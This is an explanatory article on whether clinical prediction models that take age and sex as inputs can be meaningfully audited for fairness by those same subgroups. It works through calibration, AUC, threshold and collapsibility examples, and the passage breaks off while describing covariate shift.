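# Age and sex as both model inputs and evaluation subgroups in clinical machine learning: does the design hide or reveal unfairness?

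## The two uses of age and sex, and the dispute about them

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as a heart attack or death in hospital. Age and sex are among the most common inputs. After building the model, developers often use the same two attributes again to compare how well it performs across age bands and between women and men. This comparison, called subgroup evaluation, is a common way to check a model for unfairness. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions treat groups of people equitably, have argued for years about whether a model should receive an attribute such as sex at all.

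In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, published in October 2026, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues used age and sex both as model inputs and as evaluation subgroups. They trained a neural network on records from a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care. Its main inputs were 1,585 summaries of bedside and laboratory measurements from the first six hours, plus age and sex. In the version that used only these inputs, age was the strongest predictor, with more than twice the average influence on the prediction of the next strongest, a score for the patient's motor response. Adding heart tracings and radiology reports did not improve the model. The researchers tested the version with these additions on 9,806 patients held back from training and broke the results down by group.

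| Group | Patients | Died within 30 days | AUC | Average predicted risk minus observed rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.95 | +0.4 |
| Age 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| Age 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| Age 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 |
| Men | 5,555 | 10.2% | 0.90 | −0.2 |
| Women | 4,251 | 11.1% | 0.89 | 0.0 |

The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers flagged any group whose AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure of 0.90, or whose average predicted risk differed from the observed death rate by more than two percentage points. Neither women nor men were flagged. The group aged 80 and over was flagged for its AUC, although its average predicted risk almost exactly matched its observed death rate.

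The model had each patient's age and sex when it made the predictions under test. This makes it harder to tell whether the pass shows that the model is fair to women and men, and whether the failure shows that it is unfair to the very old.

Models commonly take age and sex as inputs and are also evaluated by them. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, gave their hospital models sex and age group as inputs and then compared their performance by sex and age group. In the review *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025), 11 of 17 highly cited cardiovascular studies in the general population used sex as an input, and another five built a separate model for each sex. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, predicted death within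 two weeks among patients at seven Toronto hospitals and found a pattern similar to the one in Boston, with performance varying by age but staying consistent across sex.

### What the audit measures

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. In the Boston data it is 17.1% for patients aged 80 and over and 5.8% for those under 50. Differences by sex are smaller and depend on the setting. In the Boston unit, the death rate was slightly higher among women than among men, but among the Stanford inpatients whom Pfohl and colleagues studied, 1.6% of women and 2.7% of men died in hospital.

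Discrimination, in the statistical sense used here, is a model's ability to rank people who have the outcome above those who do not. The word also means unfair treatment, and Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, regard separating the two senses as central to the subject. The AUC measures discrimination as a probability. An AUC of 0.90 means that in a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died 90% of the time. The C-index also accounts for when outcomes occur, so a patient who dies in the second year should have a higher score than one who is still alive in the fifth.

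Within-group AUC uses only pairs from the same group, so the 0.85 for the oldest band compares people over 80 who died with people over 80 who survived, never an 85-year-old with a 40-year-old. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing such figures between groups can mislead, because the figures leave out how the model ranks members of one group against members of another.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 women a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors would then withhold surgery from women at extreme risk of cancer. The last column of the table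 shows only the loosest form of calibration, the average over a whole group. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and Ismukhamedova and colleagues found larger errors among the patients at highest predicted risk than the overall average suggested.

Once a hospital sets a threshold above which it acts, it can also measure the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. If 100 patients die and the model flagged 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.

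Net benefit adds the consequences of acting. It takes the true positives, subtracts the false positives weighted by the harm of unneeded treatment, and divides by the number of people assessed:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / people assessed, where w = t / (1 − t) and t is the threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues use surgery for ovarian tumours as their example. A threshold of 10% means doctors accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer, so w is 1/9. A model that finds 80 cancers and gives 180 false alarms per 1,000 women has a net benefit of (80 − 180/9)/1,000, or 0.06.

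### Two criteria of fairness that conflict

Judging fairness from these measures requires deciding what should be equal across groups. Two criteria are most common in the literature. In what follows, Y is the outcome, S is the model's score and A is the group.

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score S have the same outcome rate whatever their group A, so P(Y = 1 | S, A) does not depend on A. If 20% of the men with a certain score die, then 20% of the women with that score must die. Calibration within every group guarantees sufficiency, but a model can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. For example, a model that predicts a 20% risk where 10% of both women and men die is miscalibrated for both groups but still satisfies sufficiency.

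Separation requires that among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group, so P(S | Y, A) does not depend on A. Women who die must have the same distribution of scores as men who die, and likewise for survivors. Separation implies equal sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and equal within-group AUC. So if the fall in AUC across the Boston age bands is more than sampling noise, separation fails there.

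When base rates differ, a model generally cannot satisfy both sufficiency and separation. Suppose sufficiency holds, so that a score of 20% means the same death rate at any age. Because a larger share of old patients die, more of them must have high scores. An alarm set at 20% will usually go off for a larger share of old patients, including a larger share of those who survive, so specificity is lower for them and separation fails. Now suppose separation holds, so that at every age the alarm goes off for the same share of patients who die and the same share of those who survive. Because death is more common among old patients, a larger share of their alarms are correct. The same alarm then means a higher risk in an old patient than in a young one, and sufficiency fails. Paulus and Kent explain that only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

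The conflict came to light outside medicine in 2016, when an investigation found that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, gave higher risk scores to Black defendants than to white ones, even among those who did not reoffend. Its developers replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two sides had applied different criteria for fairness. Clinical audits face the same conflict, because mortality rises so steeply with age that a useful mortality model will violate at least one of the two criteria across age bands, however carefully its developers built it.

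### Leaving the attribute out

COMPAS was an attribute-blind model with respect to race because it was trained without race as an input. A model that does receive the attribute is called attribute-aware. The view that attribute-blindness makes a model fair is called fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines this formally as any rule that computes its prediction from the other variables and excludes the protected attribute. According to the paper, the idea began as a baseline and only later gained supporters. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) cites Cynthia Dwork and colleagues for the idea, although their 2011 paper is titled *Fairness Through Awareness*.

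The standard objection to unawareness is that other variables carry the same information. Height predicts sex fairly well, and a record that contains a prostate test or a pregnancy reveals it outright. The objection is older than the term, and later writers trace it to 2008 work by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini. According to *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023), unawareness stops a model from learning a direct bias from the attribute, but not an indirect one through related variables.

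Two papers show that the objection to leaving out sensitive attributes is now well established. The models in *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, exclude 15 sensitive attributes but still produce differences between groups, and the paper calls dropping an attribute "a well-known non-solution". *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which includes a survival model without sex, similarly concludes that leaving sex out does not make a model fair when the remaining variables correlate with it. These findings show that excluding an attribute does not guarantee equal results, but they don't establish that including it would make a model fairer.

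### The positions

Some researchers hold that an attribute-aware model builds existing differences between groups into its scores, which then pass subgroup evaluation. Suppose doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men. The records will show too few heart attacks among women. This is an example of label bias, in which the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, in one group than in another. A model given sex as an input will learn the low recorded rate for women. Its predictions for women will match the records, so it will appear well calibrated in the audit.

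Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, write that biases embedded in an algorithm "become hidden and legitimized". Their example concerns race and ethnicity, but the mechanism would be the same for sex. A calculator introduced in 2007 to predict the success of vaginal birth after a caesarean gave lower chances to women identified as African American or Hispanic. The likely causes of the difference were social, such as income and type of insurance, but relying on the calculator steered non-white women towards further surgery. Its developers removed race in 2021. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) also makes a legal case for this position, arguing that unawareness is the only setting consistent with the law because neither training nor decisions then use sensitive information directly.

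Opponents of exclusion argue that leaving an attribute out produces inaccurate risk estimates for some patients. An intensive-care model without age would have to give the same risk to a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with identical measurements, unless other inputs revealed their ages. Paulus and Kent make this case for race, and say that their discussion may extend to sex. They argue that when an attribute predicts the outcome and the other inputs do not capture its effect, excluding it worsens decisions for every group, and often most for minorities, because the predictions then follow the majority. Hospitals also still need to collect an attribute that the model excludes. A hospital that does not record sex, for example, cannot directly check whether its model fails women, because the usual group fairness measures require knowing who belongs to which group, as Wang, Yin and colleagues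 (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*.

Paulus and Kent limit their argument by distinguishing two kinds of decision. In the first, doctor and patient both want the most accurate risk estimate, as when deciding whether the patient should take a statin. In the second, one end of the scale is plainly better for the patient, as when allocating a scarce organ or an intensive-care bed. Patients compete in the second kind, and using a protected attribute to rank them raises the same objections as using it to grant loans. The distinction matters for the Boston model because Ismukhamedova and colleagues list both triage and communication with families among the purposes of early mortality prediction. By Paulus and Kent's reasoning, age could be a proper input when the prediction informs a conversation with the family, but a contestable one when it helps decide who gets a bed.

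A further group of arguments targets the audit itself, which on this view is uninformative without assumptions about the data. The lower AUC among the oldest patients might mean that the model neglects something important about them. It might equally mean that death in very old people depends less on what nurses and laboratories measure in the first six hours. The table fits either story. Paulus and Kent conclude from the conflict between criteria that unequal results can come from fair and unfair decisions alike, so an auditor has to know what caused them, and observational data reveal causes only under assumptions that nobody can verify. (Causal theory can state which assumptions would make equal performance the right expectation.)

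Passing a subgroup audit is not reliable evidence of fairness either. Pfohl and colleagues caution that fairness criteria may mislead when the recorded outcome is a biased proxy for the outcome of interest. Paulus and Kent give an example from intensive care, where recorded deaths serve as a proxy for deaths under ideal care, but hospitals that treat less aggressively record more deaths. If doctors also stop treatment earlier in older patients, a model will attribute the resulting deaths to age itself. The audit will compare the model's predictions with those same deaths, so detecting the error requires outside knowledge of how the data arose.

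Much of the dispute over using age and sex as inputs is therefore about how far to trust the recorded outcome. Those who would include age and sex mostly treat the recorded rates as facts a model should reproduce, while critics suspect that the rates already reflect unequal care. Comparing predictions with the same records cannot show which side is right.

### Why age and sex are not like race

Most of this debate grew up around race, and its conclusions do not apply unchanged to age and sex. One difference is that data on race are not always available. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and Chakradeo and colleagues note that Denmark prohibits or tightly limits it, whereas American hospitals routinely record race. Age and sex face no comparable barrier. Pfohl and colleagues drew a group of more than eight million patients from an insurance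 database that had no data on race. The database had the age of everyone in the group, and only 1,176 patients had an entry for sex other than male or female. Developers can therefore nearly always audit a model by age and sex, and those who leave these attributes out of a model do so by choice.

Age is also continuous, so the auditor has to choose the age groups. Ismukhamedova and colleagues used four bands, with the last starting at 80. Subasri and colleagues also used four, but put everyone aged 65 or over into one. Under that scheme, the Boston audit would have merged a band with an AUC of 0.88 and one with 0.85, and might not have produced its warning about the oldest patients.

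People most often cite biology to distinguish age and sex from race. The 2025 review *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* classes sex as a biological variable and race as a social construct that contains no biological information. It is easier to argue for using sex, and easier still for age, than for race, because bodies change with age and some diseases take a different course in women and men. But the review adds that recorded sex often also captures the effects of gender, meaning how people live and how others treat them, and that gender may be the real cause of an effect that a model attributes to sex. A coefficient for sex in a heart-disease model can thus combine a difference in arteries with a difference in how readily doctors investigate chest pain, and its size does not show how much each contributes.

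## What subgroup measures can detect when the subgroup is also an input

When a model is given the patient's sex, some checks comparing women and men pass almost automatically, some cannot detect what sex contributed, and others tend to show a gap even when every prediction is right. A small example makes the algebra easier to follow.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each sex has a high level of a blood marker. A high level triples the risk of a disease, and men have twice the risk of women at either level. We assume for now that doctors record every case correctly, because the same numbers would need a different interpretation if doctors missed cases in women.

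| Group | People | Cases | Non-cases | True risk | Attribute-aware model predicts | Attribute-blind model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high marker | 500 | 150 | 350 | 30% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Men, low marker | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Women, high marker | 500 | 75 | 425 | 15% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Women, low marker | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |

The aware model uses the marker and sex, and its predictions equal the true risks. The blind model uses only the marker. Of the 1,000 people with a high marker, 225 have the disease, so its best prediction for all of them is 22.5%. Among people with a low marker, 75 in 1,000 have the disease, so its best prediction is 7.5%.

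### Observed and expected cases

The simplest check of calibration compares the observed number of cases in a group with the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted risks for that group. Van Calster and colleagues list the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) among the standard measures. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates the group's risk.

The blind model predicts 150 cases in each sex (500 × 22.5% + 500 × 7.5%). There are actually 200 among the men and 100 among the women, so the ratios of observed to predicted cases are 1.33 and 0.67. The aware model predicts 200 and 100, so both its ratios are 1.

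That looks like a success for the aware model, but a much worse model with sex as an input could match it. Consider logistic regression, the traditional method for building clinical risk scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × male + b₂ × marker

Here p is the predicted risk, "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "marker" is 1 if the marker is high. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the outcomes that actually occurred:

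L = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. At the maximum, the slope of L with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the coefficient of any input x, the slope simplifies to Σ x(y − p), so fitting forces that sum to zero for every input in the model.

For the intercept b₀, x is 1 for everyone, so the differences between observed and predicted cases sum to zero over all 2,000 people. For b₁, x is 1 for men and 0 for women, so the differences sum to zero over the men. Subtracting the men's sum from the total shows that the differences also sum to zero over the women. The O:E ratio is therefore exactly 1 for each sex in the training data, even if the model is wrong in other ways.

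The example shows how little a model needs to pass the check by sex. A logistic regression with sex and the marker as inputs cannot reproduce the true risks, because it assumes that the marker multiplies the odds of disease, rather than the risk, by the same factor in both sexes. When fitted to the 2,000 people, it predicts risks of 29.7% and 10.3% for men and 15.3% and 4.7% for women. All four predictions are slightly off, but they still add up to the correct totals of 200 men and 100 women with the disease. The model would still pass the check by sex if a developer replaced the marker with a coin toss.

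Age, unlike sex, usually enters a model as a number with one coefficient. The fitting equation is then Σ age × (y − p) = 0, which does not force predicted and observed cases to match within each age band. Suppose a model predicts 10 cases too few among people aged 40, 20 too many among people aged 60 and 10 too few among people aged 80. The errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by age (40 × 10 − 60 × 20 + 80 × 10 = 0), so both fitting equations hold although the model is wrong in all three bands. Comparing age bands can therefore reveal that risk does not rise with age along the curve the model assumes. If the developers instead enter each age band as a separate indicator, predicted and observed cases match in those bands by construction, as they do for each sex.

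The guarantee also does not extend to combinations of subgroups. A model with one indicator for women and another for people over 80 balances each group, but it need not balance women over 80 unless the developers add a term for them.

#### What weakens the guarantee

Many developers add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, to keep the model from fitting noise. With a ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2)b₁² from L, the equation for men becomes Σ(y − p) = λb₁. Men have the higher risk here, so b₁ is positive and the model predicts too few cases among them. If the intercept carries no penalty, the model predicts too many cases among women by the same number. The penalty therefore moves the aware model part of the way towards the blind one. A lasso penalty, which subtracts λ|b₁|, can remove sex from the model entirely. The blind model predicts 50 too few cases among men, so a lasso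 penalty on the sex coefficient alone removes sex when λ is 50 or more.

Other types of model don't guarantee that predicted and observed totals match exactly for each sex, though they often come close. A single decision tree usually predicts, for everyone in a final branch, the case rate of that branch. Its totals therefore match within each branch, but they are certain to match for each sex only if no branch includes both women and men. Random forests average many trees grown on different samples, and developers usually stop training boosted trees and neural networks early, so the totals from these models may not match exactly either. Still, once a flexible model has sex as an input, an overall error for one sex is among the easiest errors to remove. The Boston neural network's near-zero average errors for women and men are about what one would expect from a model of this kind, whether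 it is good or bad.

The check is more informative on new patients, but how much more depends on where they come from. Suppose the aware model's risks are exactly right and a hospital draws another 1,000 men from the same population. By chance alone, about 95% of such samples would contain between 176 and 224 cases, giving O:E ratios from 0.88 to 1.12. So testing the model on patients held out from the same hospital's records mostly shows whether the developers had enough data. Testing it on patients from another hospital or a later decade, which it can fail badly, shows whether the difference between the sexes is still the same.

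Neher and Wolfson (2026) show in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that gaps by age and sex can remain even within one data set. Their measure is the average of observed outcome minus predicted risk in a group, which is the difference described above divided by the number of people in the group. They took 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments from the early 1990s, and used a fifth of them to fit six models of death within 30 days. All six models used age as an input, and four used 17 inputs, including sex. An algorithm then searched another 60% of the patients for groups in which predictions and outcomes differed.

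Across several models, age and sex were among the characteristics that most consistently defined such groups. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics, and the fitting equations guarantee nothing for combinations without their own term. The two simplest models, which used only age and a heart failure grade, tended to have the largest errors. The algorithm compared predictions with an estimate of how many patients would have died on one particular drug, so some of the divergence may come from that estimate and not from the models. Neher and Wolfson treat the gaps as differences in performance and leave open whether those differences are unfair.

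The same subgroup comparison can test different things depending on whether a model has the subgroup as an input. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) validates several models of outcomes after heart transplantation and breaks down the results by the recipient's sex. Only one of the models, a published score called IMPACT, has sex as an input. The calibration test adds a term for sex to each model's predictions and checks whether the fit improves. The result shows whether leaving sex out of the other models produced errors, and whether the difference between the sexes built into IMPACT still holds in new patients. An unpenalised logistic regression with sex as an input would always pass this test on its own training data.

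When a gap does appear, the guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* suggests that the model's coefficients may need adjusting for each subgroup, or that some subgroups may need a different model. For the blind model in the example, this adjustment would mean raising the predictions for men and lowering them for women, so an auditor who judges by calibration would in effect be asking the developers to add sex as an input.

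### Ranking within each sex

Among the 1,000 men there are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of a case and a non-case. In 150 × 450 = 67,500 of them the case has a high marker and the non-case a low one, so both models rank the pair correctly. In 75,000 pairs the two men have the same marker level and tie, which counts as half. In the other 17,500 pairs the order is wrong. The AUC for men is

(67,500 + 37,500) / 160,000 = 0.656

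For women, the same calculation gives 57,500 / 90,000 = 0.639. These figures are the same for the aware and blind models because, within each sex, both rank people with a high marker above people with a low one.

In a logistic regression, the term for sex adds the same constant, b₁, to every man's score. This does not change how men rank against each other, and neither does converting scores into risks. The AUC within each sex depends only on how patients of that sex rank, so neither AUC would change even if b₁ were large enough to multiply every man's predicted odds of disease by a thousand.

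The result assumes that the other coefficients stay fixed, but in practice they change when a developer adds sex and refits the model. Height, for instance, may have acted as a proxy for sex in the blind model, so its coefficient will change once sex is added. A model can also let the marker's effect differ between women and men, as trees and neural networks do when the data support it. Within-sex AUC can detect these changes, but it still can't detect a uniform upward or downward shift in the scores of one sex.

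The overall AUC does reflect the shift. Across both sexes there are 300 × 1,700 = 510,000 pairs of a case and a healthy person, and 260,000 of them consist of a man and a woman. The blind model scores 0.644 on these mixed pairs and the aware model 0.740. The other pairs don't change, so the mixed pairs account for the whole rise in overall AUC from 0.647 to 0.696. However, for pairs of a female case and a healthy man, the score falls from 0.656 to 0.422, which a cross-group version of the C-index can detect.

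This can mislead auditors who compare each group with the overall figure. Under the Boston researchers' rule, which has a tolerance of 0.03, the aware model fails for both sexes because men are 0.040 and women 0.057 below its overall figure of 0.696. The blind model passes for both, with women only 0.008 below its overall figure of 0.647. Yet the two models rank people within each sex identically, and the aware model fails only because using sex made it better at ranking the whole population.

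#### Age bands

The same effect appears with age if we relabel the men in the example as people over 65 and the women as people under 65. The model's AUC is 0.696 when an auditor puts everyone in one age band, but 0.656 and 0.639 when the auditor splits them into two. The two-band figures are lower because they leave out every pair of an older and a younger person, and those are the pairs that age helps to rank.

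Real age bands contain people of different ages, so age still contributes to the ranking within each band. It contributes less in narrower bands and almost nothing in single-year bands, which makes bands of unequal width hard to compare. In the Boston audit, the youngest band was about twice as wide as the next, and this wider age range may partly explain its high AUC. The warning about patients over 80 may have arisen partly because their AUC was compared with an overall AUC that includes pairs of old and young patients.

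*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* evaluated a model on 199,961 heart-clinic visits and found an overall AUC of 0.77. The AUC was only 0.72 to 0.74 in each of the seven subgroups it reports, which include patients aged 70 or over, those with diabetes and those with heart failure. All seven groups have a higher event rate than the clinic as a whole, and calculating the AUC within a group leaves out comparisons with healthier patients outside it, so the lower AUCs do not necessarily mean that the model serves these patients worse than average. The table has no figures for patients under 70 or without these illnesses, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from losing those comparisons and how much from sick patients being harder to rank among themselves.

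AUC also fell with age in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.868 in those aged 85 and over. Subgroups with more events tended to have lower AUCs (correlation −0.78, excluding Hispanic patients). Uncertainty intervals overlapped in 20 of 21 comparisons between subgroups, so the evidence for any single gap was weak, and no comparison by sex stood out.

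In the worked example, the AUC is higher in the group at higher risk, so more events do not always mean worse ranking. The AUC depends on how widely risk varies within the group. The aware model already predicts every true risk, so better use of the same two inputs could not close the AUC gap of 0.017 between men and women.

### One threshold for both sexes

Suppose doctors order a further test for anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The aware model flags only the 500 men with a high marker. They include 150 of the 200 male cases, so sensitivity is 75% for men. It is 0% for women because no woman's predicted risk reaches 20%. Specificity is 56% (450/800) for men and 100% for women.

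The blind model predicts 22.5% for everyone with a high marker and flags all 1,000 of them. Sensitivity is now 75% for both men (150/200) and women (75/100). Specificity is 56% for men and 53% for women.

Let c be the score that corresponds to a 20% risk. The aware logistic model flags a woman if the rest of her record contributes at least c − b₀, and a man if the rest of his contributes at least c − b₀ − b₁, which is lower when b₁ is positive. A lower cutoff can only add people to those flagged, both with and without the disease, so sensitivity for men rises or stays the same, and specificity falls or stays the same. If male and female cases have otherwise similar records, men have higher sensitivity. In the example, 75% of the cases in each sex have a high marker, so sex alone accounts for the gap. Age will usually have a stronger effect, because risk differs more between old and young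 than between women and men.

The size of the gap depends on where the doctors put the threshold. At 12% both models flag everyone with a high marker, so every measure based on who gets flagged is the same for both. At 50% neither model flags anybody, and sensitivity is 0% in both sexes under both models. This matters for audits that use a default threshold, such as the one in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), which compares sensitivity and specificity in each subgroup with those in everyone else at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The formulas for both measures use only people with the same outcome, so the paper classes them as measures that do not depend on how common the disease is. But when a model has sex as an input, the difference in base rates affects its predictions, and sensitivity and specificity change as a result.

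Auditors often interpret such gaps as favouritism. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients treated for opioid addiction, compares groups by race, ethnicity and age using ratios of sensitivity and of false-positive rates. It interprets a low sensitivity ratio as a sign that the model favours some groups when predicting positive outcomes. If the ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, the aware model in the example scores 0 for sensitivity, the worst possible score, and the blind model scores 1, the best possible. For false-positive rates, the aware model scores 0 and the blind model scores 0.93.

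An auditor using these ratios would call the aware model unfair to women, even though the women it does not flag have a risk of at most 15% and the doctors have decided that a risk below 20% does not justify the test. The blind model achieves equal sensitivity by predicting 22.5% for 500 women whose true risk is 15%. This finds 75 more cases but sends 425 healthy women for a test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harms of missed disease and unneeded testing, which net benefit, unlike sensitivity, takes into account.

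Van Calster and colleagues call a performance measure proper if, in expectation, no set of wrong probabilities can score better than the correct ones. They find that every measure based on classifying people as high or low risk is improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the prevalence, which is 15% in the example. Requiring equal sensitivity across subgroups has a similar weakness. Only the blind model meets this requirement, even though its probabilities are wrong for everyone and the aware model's are right for everyone.

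The verdicts on the two models come out as follows.

| Comparison | Aware model (men / women) | Blind model (men / women) | Which model an auditor would call unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.33 / 0.67 | Blind |
| AUC, men against women | 0.656 / 0.639 | 0.656 / 0.639 | Neither, unless a gap of 0.017 counts |
| AUC, each sex against the overall AUC, tolerance 0.03 | 0.040 / 0.057 below | 0.009 above / 0.008 below | Aware |
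| Sensitivity at 20% | 75% / 0% | 75% / 75% | Aware |
| Specificity at 20% | 56% / 100% | 56% / 53% | Aware |

Studies of larger models find similar disagreement between measures. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared several methods for making a model that predicts death in intensive care fairer. The same method could look quite different when judged by accuracy and AUC, by sensitivity or by false-positive rate. In the simulated patients of *KAISEN*, the method that calibrated better was the unreliable one for equalising error rates, so that audit reports several measures instead of a single fairness score. Neher and Wolfson's algorithm also picked out different groups of heart-attack patients when it searched for gaps in sensitivity or precision instead of calibration.

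### Rebuilding the overall figure from subgroup values

The AUC gives odd results here because the overall value depends on more than the values for men and women. Statisticians discuss this issue as collapsibility, mostly for measures of treatment effect. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) defines a measure as collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) also gives a stricter definition, in which the measure has the same value in every subgroup and in the whole population.

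The weighted-average definition also applies to measures of a model's performance. Many of these divide one total by another, such as flagged cases by all cases. Any such measure is collapsible, and each subgroup's weight is its share of the denominator.

| Measure | Weight of each sex | Overall value from the values by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 20%, aware model | Number of cases | (200 × 75% + 100 × 0%) / 300 = 50% |
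| Specificity at 20%, aware model | Number of non-cases | (800 × 56.25% + 900 × 100%) / 1,700 = 79% |
| O:E ratio, blind model | Number of expected cases | (150 × 1.33 + 150 × 0.67) / 300 = 1.00 |
| Brier score, aware model | Number of people | (1,000 × 0.150 + 1,000 × 0.0875) / 2,000 = 0.119 |

Precision, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is also collapsible, with each subgroup weighted by the number of people flagged in it. Net benefit at a given threshold is collapsible too, with each subgroup weighted by the number of people in it.

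The AUC is not. A weighted average of 0.656 and 0.639 must lie between them, and the aware model's overall AUC is 0.696. Rebuilding it takes a third number, the score of 0.740 on pairs of a man and a woman:

(160,000 × 0.656 + 90,000 × 0.639 + 260,000 × 0.740) / 510,000 = 0.696

More than half the weight falls on the mixed pairs, which tables of results by sex leave out. This share grows when there are more groups of similar size. In an audit with ten equally sized age bands and equal event rates, nine in ten pairs would consist of patients from different bands.

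Collapsible measures have a different weakness: errors can cancel out, as they did in the Boston averages. The blind model's overall O:E ratio is a perfect 1.00, although it expects 25% fewer cases than there are among men and 50% more than there are among women. The same can happen inside a subgroup. The logistic regression fitted earlier has a ratio of exactly 1 for women overall, but 0.98 for women with a high marker and 1.07 for women with a low one. Al Noman and colleagues found the same problem in their intensive-care data, where results for a single attribute hid differing errors among combinations of attributes, including some of the larger ones. But finer groups are smaller, and *KAISEN* points out that a small group may show no significant gap merely because it has too few patients.

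Collapsibility does not make a measure comparable between groups either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. The aware model scores 0.150 for men and 0.0875 for women, so it seems to do worse for men, although its predicted risks are exactly right for both. The scores differ because outcomes are harder to predict at a risk of 30% than at 5%. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* reports scores ranging from 0.12 for all patients to 0.20 for those with severe kidney disease, 42% of whom had the event, and warns against reading such differences as poor calibration in the subgroup.

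## When equal performance across groups should be expected

Even exactly correct predictions can produce unequal performance scores for women and men. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out when to expect this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They call subgroup evaluation "disaggregated evaluation." The paper mostly assumes the best possible model, trained on unlimited, representative data. Under that assumption, any gap must come from differences between the groups themselves.

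The paper also assumes that accurate prediction for every group promotes fairness. This assumption is reasonable when people at higher risk gain more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it. It does not extend to allocating scarce organs or intensive-care beds, where Paulus and Kent found the use of protected attributes contestable.

### The best model with and without the attribute

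X stands for all inputs other than the attribute A. The best attribute-blind model predicts E[Y | X], the share of people with the same inputs who have the outcome. The best attribute-aware model predicts E[Y | X, A], the share among people with the same inputs in the same group. In the example of 2,000 people, E[Y | X] for those with a high marker is 22.5%, while E[Y | X, A] is 30% for men and 15% for women.

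One equation links the two:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a | X)

The blind prediction is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by how likely a person with those inputs is to belong to each group. Half the people with a high marker are men, so the blind model predicts 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15% = 22.5%. The two predictions are the same if people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group, or if a person's group can be determined from the inputs.

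### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe differences between groups. In some graphs the inputs cause the outcome, as is common in prognosis, where high blood pressure today contributes to a heart attack years later. In others the outcome causes the inputs, as is common in diagnosis, where an existing tumour causes bleeding. Age or sex is linked to the inputs or the outcome through unmeasured factors that vary between groups, and is not itself a cause in these graphs.

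**Covariate shift** means that the groups have different inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk whatever their group. Atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, may be an example. *A Discussion of the Contemporary Prediction Models for Atrial Fibrillation* describes a study in which men's greater height entirely explained their higher risk. If that is right, a man and a woman of the same height have the same risk, and adding sex to a model that already uses height would not improve it.

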